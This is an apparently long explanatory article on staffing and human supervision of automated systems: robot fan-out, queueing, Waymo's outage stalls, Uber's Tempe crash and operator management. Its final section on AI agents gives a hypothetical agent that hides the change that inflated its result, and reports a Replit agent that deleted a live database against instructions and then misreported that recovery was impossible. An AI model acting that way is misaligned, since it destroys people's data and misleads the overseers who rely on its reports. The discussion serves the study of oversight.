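Designers can raise fan-out by making robots more independent or by reducing the time an operator spends helping each one, but Olsen and Goodrich point out that these two goals can conflict. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions can work alone for longer, but the instructions take longer to write. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, but usually doesn't get more work done.

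The formula assumes that the robots need help one at a time. Ten robots keep the supervisor busy every minute, so each one has to need help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. If a blocked junction stops all ten at once, the last robot waits nine minutes.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT):

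FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the robots wait two minutes on average, fan-out falls from 10 to 9/3 + 1 = 4. The wait includes time in a queue and time before the supervisor notices that a robot needs help.

A waiting robot doesn't use up the supervisor's time, so the new formula penalizes delay rather than literally measuring how the supervisor's time is spent. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit, not a prediction. The formula is also somewhat circular because the waiting time depends on the number of robots, so a designer needs a separate way to estimate the waiting time.

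### Why waiting rises so steeply

Queueing theory provides one. Suppose requests arrive at random, and handling times vary randomly around an average of s (technically, they follow an exponential distribution). If one supervisor is busy for a fraction u of the time, the average wait before help starts is:

W = s × u/(1 − u)

The table uses a handling time of one minute. The last column applies the standard call-centre formula to ten supervisors who share a single queue and are equally busy.

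| Time busy | Average wait, one supervisor | Average wait, ten sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 min | Under 1 s |
| 70% | 2 min 20 s | 4 s |
| 80% | 4 min | 12 s |
| 90% | 9 min | 40 s |
| 95% | 19 min | 1 min 39 s |

Raising the share of time a single supervisor is busy from 50% to 70% adds little more than a minute to a machine's wait, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds ten. A supervisor who is nearly always busy has almost no spare time, so even a small backlog that builds up by chance takes a long time to clear.

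People also work less well when they are very busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the warehouse supervisor should have about seven robots, not ten.

Sharing a queue of requests among operators helps greatly, because some robots need little help while others need a lot. This works only if the requests are independent. One event that affects every machine can overwhelm the whole team at once, just as a shared cause can make two sensors fail together.

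### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis began stalling at dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote assistance agents to confirm that they should go. This had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many requests came at once that the agents fell behind, and cars waited in congested streets. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and directed the cars to park.

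Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. At a hearing in March, city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). If most of these happened at dark lights, there was roughly one such stoppage for every four or five lights crossed. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure probably counts stoppages rather than separate cars, because only 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area during the worst hours.

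People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, SFCTA reports. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which they needed to get cars moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once.

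The later evidence is consistent with Waymo's explanation, but it doesn't show how overloaded the agents were. In January, Waymo cited trade secrets in declining to give state officials a timeline or the number of stalled cars, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the March hearing, it would not disclose how long cars had blocked traffic, the ratio of remote operators to cars, or when it would have more capacity. In May, at state regulators' request, Waymo submitted more information on its procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026).

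Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, called the event an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. This seems right, because Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars. The requests became dangerous as the fleet grew, even though each one was still reasonable by itself.

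Adding agents might not have been enough. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately, because an agent who takes requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that is still blocked by another.

Waymo says it can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power outage, so that cars don't need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights. This addresses the cause of the surge in requests. It also removes a human check, so the company needs to show that its cars cross these intersections safely without one. A mistaken message would affect every car that received it.

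### What experiments on drones and robots found

The number of machines one person can handle varies widely across laboratory studies. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which people controlled 1 to 12 drones or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could manage up to 16 missiles before their performance fell, close to the limit of 17 aircraft found in air traffic control studies. Much of the variation comes from differences in automation, since people can supervise fewer machines when more of the work is manual.

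Cummings and Mitchell's experiment gives a better idea of how the time is spent. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking targets, using one of four versions of the software. The simplest version showed a table of times, and the most automated one armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed the attack within 30 seconds. Each person did one half-hour session with 7 unexpected changes of plan and another with 13.

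| Reason a drone was waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|
| The person was working on its problem | 82 s |
| The person was busy with another drone | 35 s |
| The person had not noticed the problem | 264 s |

Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When the researchers put the waiting times from the harder session into their formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36% for the most automated version of the software and by up to 67% for the others.

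One version of the display predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes to help people manage them. People became so absorbed in preventing future bottlenecks that they neglected drones that already needed attention. A display that makes planning easier can therefore reduce the number of machines one person can supervise (fan-out).

Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages mean little. Everyone supervised four drones, so the capacity limits were calculated from the formula, not observed by adding drones until people failed. Olsen and Goodrich suggest a more direct test: adding robots until the team stops achieving more, though this takes many trials. An alternative that needs fewer trials is to give people more robots than they can use and count how many are working effectively on average. In both tests, the limit may come from the robots getting in each other's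 way rather than from the person supervising them.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use such measurements to calculate interaction effort, which is hard to observe because people can think about a robot without touching the controls.

Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012) reviewed 53 publications for Canada's defence department in *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review*. They found that supervising more vehicles generally raised workload and lowered situation awareness, but had inconsistent effects on task performance. A designer should therefore measure task performance directly, since a supervisor may feel busier and still do the job well.

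Too little work is also a problem. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency can lower situation awareness, though their experiment did not test this. Mackworth's clock-watching experiment is consistent with this. A supervisor who has to spot problems unaided can therefore have too few machines as well as too many. A supervisor who only answers requests depends less on vigilance, because each request draws their attention, but may still need time to understand a situation after a quiet hour.

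### Remote driving and remote assistance

A remote driver steers and brakes over a communications link and normally has to attend to one vehicle continuously, while a remote assistant only gives advice and can help many vehicles in turn.

In early 2026, Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, and six robotaxi and self-driving companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. These four replies show the range:

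| Company | What remote staff can do | What it disclosed about staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Give advice. In rare cases, prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph | About 70 agents on duty for more than 3,000 cars |
| Tesla | Give advice and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Two centres, no numbers |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | No numbers, but it reduces robotaxi availability if staff are stretched |
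| Aurora | Give information and advice | Two sites, no numbers |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla staff can take direct control of a car only when it is stationary and other methods have failed. Tesla says it allows this because moving a badly placed car remotely is quicker than sending someone. Direct control might have cleared some streets during the power cut, but each car would have needed an operator's full attention.

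Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same staffing figures, which work out to about 43 cars per agent. Agents work as a pool, each taking a request from any car they are qualified to help and then returning to the pool. No agent watches a fixed group of cars, so the ratio is not a fan-out of 43. Some of the 70 agents are specialists who handle collisions and other emergencies, and not every car is on the road at once.

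Waymo defends these numbers in its letter by explaining that an exchange typically lasts seconds and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Requests per mile have also fallen as the software has improved. Waymo forecasts demand by city, time of day and expected mileage to decide how many agents it needs.

According to the published figures, 70 agents are on duty at any time, which adds up to 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars provide about 400,000 paid rides a week. That leaves at most 106 seconds of an agent's time per ride, even if the agents never pause, so people can't be routinely driving the cars remotely. But 106 seconds is enough for several brief exchanges, so these figures don't show how often the cars need help.

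Critics complain mainly that self-driving car companies do not disclose how often their remote staff intervene. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies refused to provide these figures. It argues that the public needs them to judge how autonomous the cars are, and that no federal standards govern the remote staff's work. The companies answer that the figures are confidential and could help competitors. They also emphasise that their vehicles can reject bad advice, but a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading passengers after a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer.

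The senator's office is also concerned about communication delays, which average between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way. Delays of this size matter for remote driving, but for remote assistance the wait for a free agent can matter far more. Using Waymo's agents in the Philippines instead of the United States adds about a tenth of a second, while the power cut added minutes to the wait. Waymo's reported average response time of "a matter of seconds" doesn't rule out occasional waits of minutes.

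Some regulators have set a fixed ratio instead. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress, which cites Waymo's many more cars per operator as proof that its cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. A fixed ratio is easy to inspect, but it can waste staff when cars rarely need help, and it doesn't guarantee a quick response when many need help at once. A maximum waiting time would be closer to what the public needs because it also applies during a surge.

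When Bray-Miners and colleagues wrote in 2012, most military drone missions still needed several people per vehicle because monitoring and controlling each one was complex, even though people in simulations had managed a dozen. Limits found in simulations are a poor guide to staffing if the real job includes tasks that the simulations leave out.

For remotely operated ships, the number one person should supervise changes during the voyage. Suppose a ship in open water needs ten minutes of attention after every hour it runs alone. Its fan-out is 60/10 + 1 = 7. In a narrow channel, the same ship may need someone's full attention, so its fan-out is 1. If three ships have to enter port on the same tide, they need three supervisors at once. A company that staffs for the average workload will have too few supervisors during the most dangerous part of the voyage.

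### A staffing procedure

Suppose a company has 1,000 robotaxis on the road. Each normally sends one request an hour, which takes an agent 30 seconds. Then a power cut affects 300 of the cars, and each of those sends a request every five minutes. (These figures are invented.)

| Situation | Requests per minute | Agents needed just to keep up | Result with 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 17 | 8.3 | 69% busy, average wait under 2 s |
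| Power cut | 72 | 36 | Queue grows by about 48 requests a minute at first |
| Power cut, after a message to the fleet prevents 90% of requests from affected cars | 18 | 8.8 | 74% busy |

On a normal day, 12 agents seem generous. In the power cut, the queue stops growing only when so many cars are stuck that few are left to send new requests. The company could plan for this as follows:

1. **Measure demand.** Record how often each type of request occurs and how long it takes, by place and time of day. Include the slowest cases, and requests that the machine should have sent but didn't.
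2. **Set maximum waits.** Base them on what the machine is doing in the meantime. A car stopped in a traffic lane might need an answer within 20 seconds in 99 cases out of 100, while a parked car can wait longer. An average is not enough, because it can hide a few very long waits.
3. **Staff the busy hours.** Start with enough people to keep each of them busy for no more than about 70% of the time, then check the waits against the limits. Don't count people who are on a break or not qualified for the request.
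4. **Plan for correlated peaks.** List events that could affect many machines together, such as power cuts, storms, network failures and faulty software updates. Estimate the requests from each one, including repeat requests, and add the calls from passengers and emergency services.
5. **Reduce the peak.** Let one decision cover many machines where the situation really is the same. Bring in reserve staff, and take machines out of service before the queue gets too long, as Zoox does. Keep separate staff for the emergency hotline so that a flood of routine requests can't block it.
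6. **Make the machine safe while it waits.** Each machine needs a time limit after which it goes to a safe state by itself. Aurora requires that its lorries stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. A robotaxi approaching a dark junction should look for a place to wait before it enters the queue of traffic, because it may not be able to pull over afterwards.

The last step also limits the harm from a staffing mistake. If the company underestimates a surge, passengers will be delayed, but their cars will be parked at the kerb rather than waiting in a junction, where they may delay an ambulance.

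## Selecting, training and managing supervisors

A company can have enough supervisors and still manage them in a way that prevents them from doing the job. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, even though Uber had a supervisor in every test car.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died at the scene. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the "operator", Uber's term for the supervisor in the driver's seat.

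| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead, and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Laser sensors class her as an unknown object, a vehicle and finally a bicycle, with several changes | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Treats her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
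| 1.2 | Finds that it can't steer round her, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, although the company's operators routinely met such pedestrians and practised for them with motorised dummies.

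Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried about violent braking for hazards that weren't there. When the software detected an emergency, it waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it gave the operator no signal that it was waiting. If the software still couldn't avoid the crash within its braking limits after that second, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at the limit of 7 m/s², with the quicker onset that Uber later allowed, would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 23 mph.

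The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, the operator looked down towards the console 34% of the time. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat and that she was looking at Uber's staff messaging program on a work phone, which would mean that her job itself caused the distraction.

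Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter, and removed the second person so that it could run more cars. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's remaining operator now had to look away from the road to make notes, and had no colleague beside her who might have objected to her using a phone.

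Managers could have used the camera to check on the operator, but they seldom looked at recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in 11 months. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. Frequent checks would not have taken much work. Ten random still images from her last drive would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of her looking down, and several such images would have given a manager reason to watch the video.

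The system warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to take over. Uber had asked her to keep watching software that had already driven her round this route 73 times. Its managers had removed her colleague and rarely checked on her. These failings in control design and human factors made each other worse, because the engineers had suppressed and disabled braking on the assumption that an alert operator would step in, while the managers had removed some of the things that might have kept her alert.

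### Which single fix would have been enough

The NTSB calculates that the operator could have stopped the car short of Herzberg by braking fully about two seconds before impact. Fixes that depend on a person can therefore be judged by whether they would have led the operator to brake by then.

| Change | Reason to think it would have worked | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Volvo's own braking on | In Volvo's simulations of 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the rest | Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly |
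| Improve Uber's software | In Uber's simulation, a later version braked more than four seconds before impact and avoided her | Uber wrote that version after the crash |
| Sound a chime when the operator looks away for three seconds | It would have sounded three seconds before impact | It leaves about one second to look up, understand and brake |
| Keep the second operator | A colleague might have seen Herzberg, or discouraged the phone | The colleague might have been typing a note |
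| Give more training | Little | The operator had done at least three weeks, including pedestrian hazards |

The best candidate for a fix is leaving the Volvo's automatic braking on, which would probably have saved Herzberg without any change in how Uber managed its staff. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety centre, re-created the crash on a test track with a standard Volvo, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

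It would not have made the test programme safe, however, because the Volvo's system could prevent or soften only certain kinds of collision. For the rest, Uber still relied on an operator whom nobody was checking. A second operator would have been less certain to help in this crash but might help with many more kinds of hazard. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had made all of these changes and limited the cars to 25 mph.

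### Who takes the blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Her main examples are Air France flight 447 and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early headlines about Three Mile Island blamed human error, and press coverage mentioned the confusing control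 room much later, if at all.

Elish does not think operators are blamed for every accident with an automated system. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The operators had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. People seem more likely to blame operators when an accident is dramatic and the first reports come before the investigation.

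The Uber operator fits the idea only in part. She could have watched the road, and would then probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only". But she did not choose to work alone or to have the car's emergency braking switched off. Her lawyer argued that with one person in the car, a crash was only a matter of time. Both arguments can be right, because an operator can be at fault for a lapse that her employer should have expected and prepared for.

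Elish's evidence is a handful of well-known accidents and the press coverage of them, so it can't show how often operators take more than their share of blame. A company can still use her idea before an accident by asking whom it would hold responsible if a machine hurt someone, and then checking whether that person has the information, time and authority to prevent it.

### Choosing supervisors and setting their hours

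Managers first have to decide what the job consists of. CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) reports that safety operators in Singapore reject the idea that they "sit there and do nothing". Their duties include giving feedback on how the vehicle performs. This makes the job more interesting and draws on the operator's judgement. But Uber's tablet shows the risk of combining such duties with watching the road, so they should wait until the vehicle has stopped or belong to a second person.

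Uber selected operators mainly on their driving records and rejected anyone with a major traffic violation in the previous three years. These are sensible minimum standards, but the NTSB ruled out the operator's licence, experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. A good driver isn't necessarily good at watching a car drive itself. A trial shift with planted faults would test that skill better, though research on vigilance suggests that few people, if any, can watch a reliable machine for hours without help.

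Rest breaks are similarly limited in what they can prevent. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber let operators drive for up to 4.5 hours before a required break and up to 10 hours in all. It later cut this to two hours before a break and four hours a shift in the driver's seat. These limits are better, but having two operators swap seats every half-hour would be closer to what Mackworth's vigilance experiments support. Shorter shifts would not have prevented the crash, since the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

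### Authority, incentives and reporting

A supervisor who sees a problem also has to feel free to act on it. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that on US aircraft carriers, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck has a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. Superiors may review the decision afterwards but do not punish the sailor for being wrong. After the Tempe crash, Uber gave every employee the right to request a halt to testing. This was an improvement, but a request still leaves the decision to someone else, and a supervisor who has only seconds to act needs the authority to stop the machine at once.

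Pay can discourage supervisors from using their authority to stop machines. As a made-up example, suppose that stopping warehouse robots costs the company £200 and an injury costs it £2 million. The company should want a stop whenever the chance of an injury is above 200/2,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the supervisor loses £20 of bonus for every stop and expects an injury to cost her £20,000 in lost earnings. She gains financially from stopping the robots only if the chance is above 20/20,000, or 1 in 1,000. When the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the company should want a stop, but she is better off financially if she lets the robots run.

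The simplest correction is to leave stops out of the supervisor's bonus. She will then stop the robots too often by some measures, but the company can reduce that by reviewing the stops with her and improving the displays. Rewarding few interventions would be worse than paying no bonus, because a supervisor can earn the reward by not looking. Rewarding approvals per hour has the same problem when the job is to check a machine's proposals.

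Uber's operator bonus depended on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, not speed. The Tempe operator received a bonus for the last quarter of 2017, but none of these criteria required anyone to check whether she was watching the road. Uber could have measured that with the camera it already had.

Companies also need supervisors to report their own mistakes, because many of these never show up in the data. Uber encouraged operators to report themselves and each other. But its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while driving, and nine of the 18 operators it caught lost their jobs, so operators took a big risk by reporting themselves. Operators also became less likely to report each other once they worked alone.

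Since 1976, US pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their own mistakes to a system run by NASA. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the regulator will normally not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A company that supervises machines could similarly waive penalties for lapses of attention that supervisors report, but still penalize them for covering the camera that monitors them. It would have to publish these rules in advance, because people won't report mistakes if a manager decides afterwards which ones to forgive.

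### What happens to unused skills

Bainbridge argued that supervisors lose the skills they need to take over. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. After introducing it, the centres used it on some days but not on others.

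The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Average adenomas found | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Average advanced adenomas found | 0.062 | 0.063 |

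The share of patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The drop in the average number of adenomas was not statistically significant, and detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The patients in the two periods differed in age, sex and reasons for referral. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that such differences may remain even after adjustment. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Doctors do much of their searching during withdrawal and find less if they hurry. The study also had no comparison group of centres that never used AI, which would have shown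 whether detection fell that winter anyway.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so it would be surprising if three months of partial AI use had erased much of their skill. They may have searched less actively because they had got used to the markers. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. Reminders and feedback might correct that habit faster than retraining.

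Other evidence suggests that using AI does not erode skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls their results a reassuring signal. A hospital also has to weigh any loss of skill against what AI adds. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If using AI raises the rate by 8.1 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 when it is off, the hospital's overall detection rate rises when AI is on for more than 6/(6 + 8.1), or about 43%, of colonoscopies. This is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different settings. But it shows why a loss of skill matters most where people often have to work without the machine, or where the machine tends to fail on the hardest cases.

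In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly still good, even if they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

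US rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Pilots also have to practise some emergencies by hand in a simulator, including the loss of reliable airspeed readings, which the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle. On ordinary flights, the regulator only encourages hand flying. In 2013, after data showed an increase in manual handling errors, it asked airlines to promote the practice when conditions were suitable, but it set no minimum number of hours.

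Casner's results suggest that supervisors need to practise diagnosing problems as well as steering. A warehouse supervisor who drives a robot by hand once a month will probably still be able to drive it, but she also needs to practise finding out why 30 robots have stopped when the floor map is wrong.

### Crew resource management

When two people supervise a machine together, they also have to learn to work as a pair. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other crew members knew that fuel was getting low but did not warn him forcefully enough. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. US investigators recommended training captains to consult their crews and crews to be more assertive.

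Airlines developed this into crew resource management, or CRM. Crews learn to brief each other before a difficult phase of flight, say aloud who has control, and repeat important messages back. The calm handover on US Airways flight 1549 is a small example. A junior pilot with a concern learns to state the problem first, then propose an action, and finally take control if the captain doesn't respond and the danger is immediate.

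*Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations of the training. It had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but the evaluations provided too little evidence to tell whether it reduced accidents. That effect is hard to measure because airline crashes are so rare that an evaluation would need a huge number of flights, and because aircraft, air traffic control and weather forecasting all improved in the same decades.

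Better behaviour probably brings some benefit, but CRM has limits. European airlines already had to provide it by 2009, yet cooperation between the pilots of Air France 447 still broke down. Two people who look at the same wrong display can also agree on the wrong answer. CRM works best when the second person has a separate source of information, which in a test car can be as simple as a clear view of the road. After the Tempe crash, Uber trained its pairs in communication and told the person in the passenger seat to watch the road as well as make notes.

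### High reliability and normal accidents

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with few serious accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts called the aircraft carriers they studied high-reliability organisations, and other researchers applied the term to air traffic control and some nuclear plants. People in these organisations look for small failures before they grow, distrust simple explanations, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do, whatever their rank. Several people often watch for the same danger.

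A serious objection is that researchers chose these organisations because they had good records and then described what they did. Organisations that had accidents might have done the same things. To find out, researchers would have to rate many organisations on these practices and then count their accidents. Hospitals have reported fewer serious errors after adopting the practices, but mostly from before-and-after comparisons without a control group. Carriers also have far more spare people than most companies would pay for. The practices are plausible and many are cheap, so they are worth trying, but using them does not prove that a system is safe.

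The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good management could ever be enough to prevent accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by their complexity and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled one, a disturbance spreads quickly and leaves little slack for recovery. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into an accident no one could have foreseen. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even though they may be rare.

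Three Mile Island was Perrow's leading example. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, while valves left shut after a test blocked the emergency supply. As Elish recounts, the operators had no direct reading of how much water there was. They concluded that there was too much and turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor core melted. Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make things worse by adding complexity, and that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

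His theory is hard to test because it doesn't predict how often such accidents should happen, and almost any accident looks complex in hindsight. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) gives it some support. The book uncovered a series of dangerous near misses in the US control of nuclear weapons, which had an apparently excellent record.

Part of the Tempe crash resembles Perrow's account. Two safety systems interfered with each other's radar, so Uber switched one off. But Uber's engineers later solved the problem by changing the frequency of its radars and working with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. The rest of the crash wasn't hard to foresee either. Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman of the NTSB, called it "predictable and avoidable". Companies should be slow to call an accident normal, in Perrow's sense, if they removed the protections themselves. Perrow's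 argument applies better to deciding whether to build a system at all, especially one that can't stop safely.

### How organisations drift towards danger

Uber removed its protections one at a time, and at least some of the decisions had a sensible reason. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained how this happens in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's way of working as a point inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes broke if it crosses the first, its workload is too high if it crosses the second, and its work is no longer safe if it crosses the third. Managers push away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff push away from the second by finding easier ways to work. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the third.

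People feel the first two boundaries every day, in budgets and tiredness, but they often can't see the third until they cross it. Having several layers of protection makes the third boundary even harder to see, because removing one layer usually has no noticeable effect.

Uber's record in Tempe shows how little uneventful trips prove about safety. Its cars had travelled the 11.2-mile crash route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal crash for every 80 to 100 million miles, so even a fleet several times as dangerous would probably have covered that distance without killing anyone. The trips therefore could not show whether one operator was as safe as two.

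Rasmussen's theory describes a tendency and does not predict when an organisation will cross the boundary of safe operation. It also explains past accidents more easily than it could explain a company that cut costs and stayed safe. But it suggests a practical remedy, which is to make the boundary visible. Rasmussen preferred this to safety campaigns, which he thought counter the tendency only while they last. In a test programme, managers could track how often operators look away in randomly chosen video and how late they respond to planted hazards. If either figure gets worse after a change, managers can reverse the change before anyone is hurt.

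Before removing a layer of protection, they can also list which other protections depend on it. At Uber, this would have meant asking the engineers who had disabled the Volvo's braking whether one operator was enough. Someone independent has to ask such questions, but when Uber removed the second operator to run more cars, it had no safety department, and its head of operations was also doing the safety manager's job. After the crash, it set up a separate safety department led by someone with a background in safety management.

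## Supervising AI agents that work on computers

An AI agent that works on a computer usually has one supervisor, the person who gave it the task. Suppose a manager at the warehouse asks an agent to reduce late orders by improving the dispatch software. Three hours later the agent has changed 40 files and reports that late orders fell by 30% in a test on last month's data. The report omits that the new software no longer counts cancelled orders as late, which accounts for most of the fall.

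### What changes with a software agent

The manager has nothing obvious to check this result against. A thermostat has a set temperature, and the school bus in Austin either had its stop arms out or didn't. But nobody at the warehouse had decided whether a cancelled order can count as late, so only someone who understands the business can see that the agent chose badly.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent also reported on its own work, and it wrongly said that recovery was impossible.

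Agents produce text much faster than anyone can read it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second for coding agents, while an adult reads about 5. Someone running three agents would have to read at least 19 times faster than normal to keep up.

Software also has some advantages for a supervisor. The manager can run the agent on a copy of the dispatch system, undo its changes to files, and pause it for an hour without risking a physical crash. But a payment or a leaked customer list is harder to take back, and stopping an agent halfway through a database change can leave the data in a worse state than either finishing the change or never starting it.

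The lessons about people carry over best, because the supervisor is still a person. There is now direct evidence from software work that people miss rare dangers among routine prompts and rely too much on what the machine reports. Queueing math also applies to agents that stop and wait for answers. The specific limits are one alarm every ten minutes in control rooms, ten seconds for a driver to take over a car, and 70% busy time for drone operators, and applying them to someone reading code is guesswork.

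### How developers oversee agents

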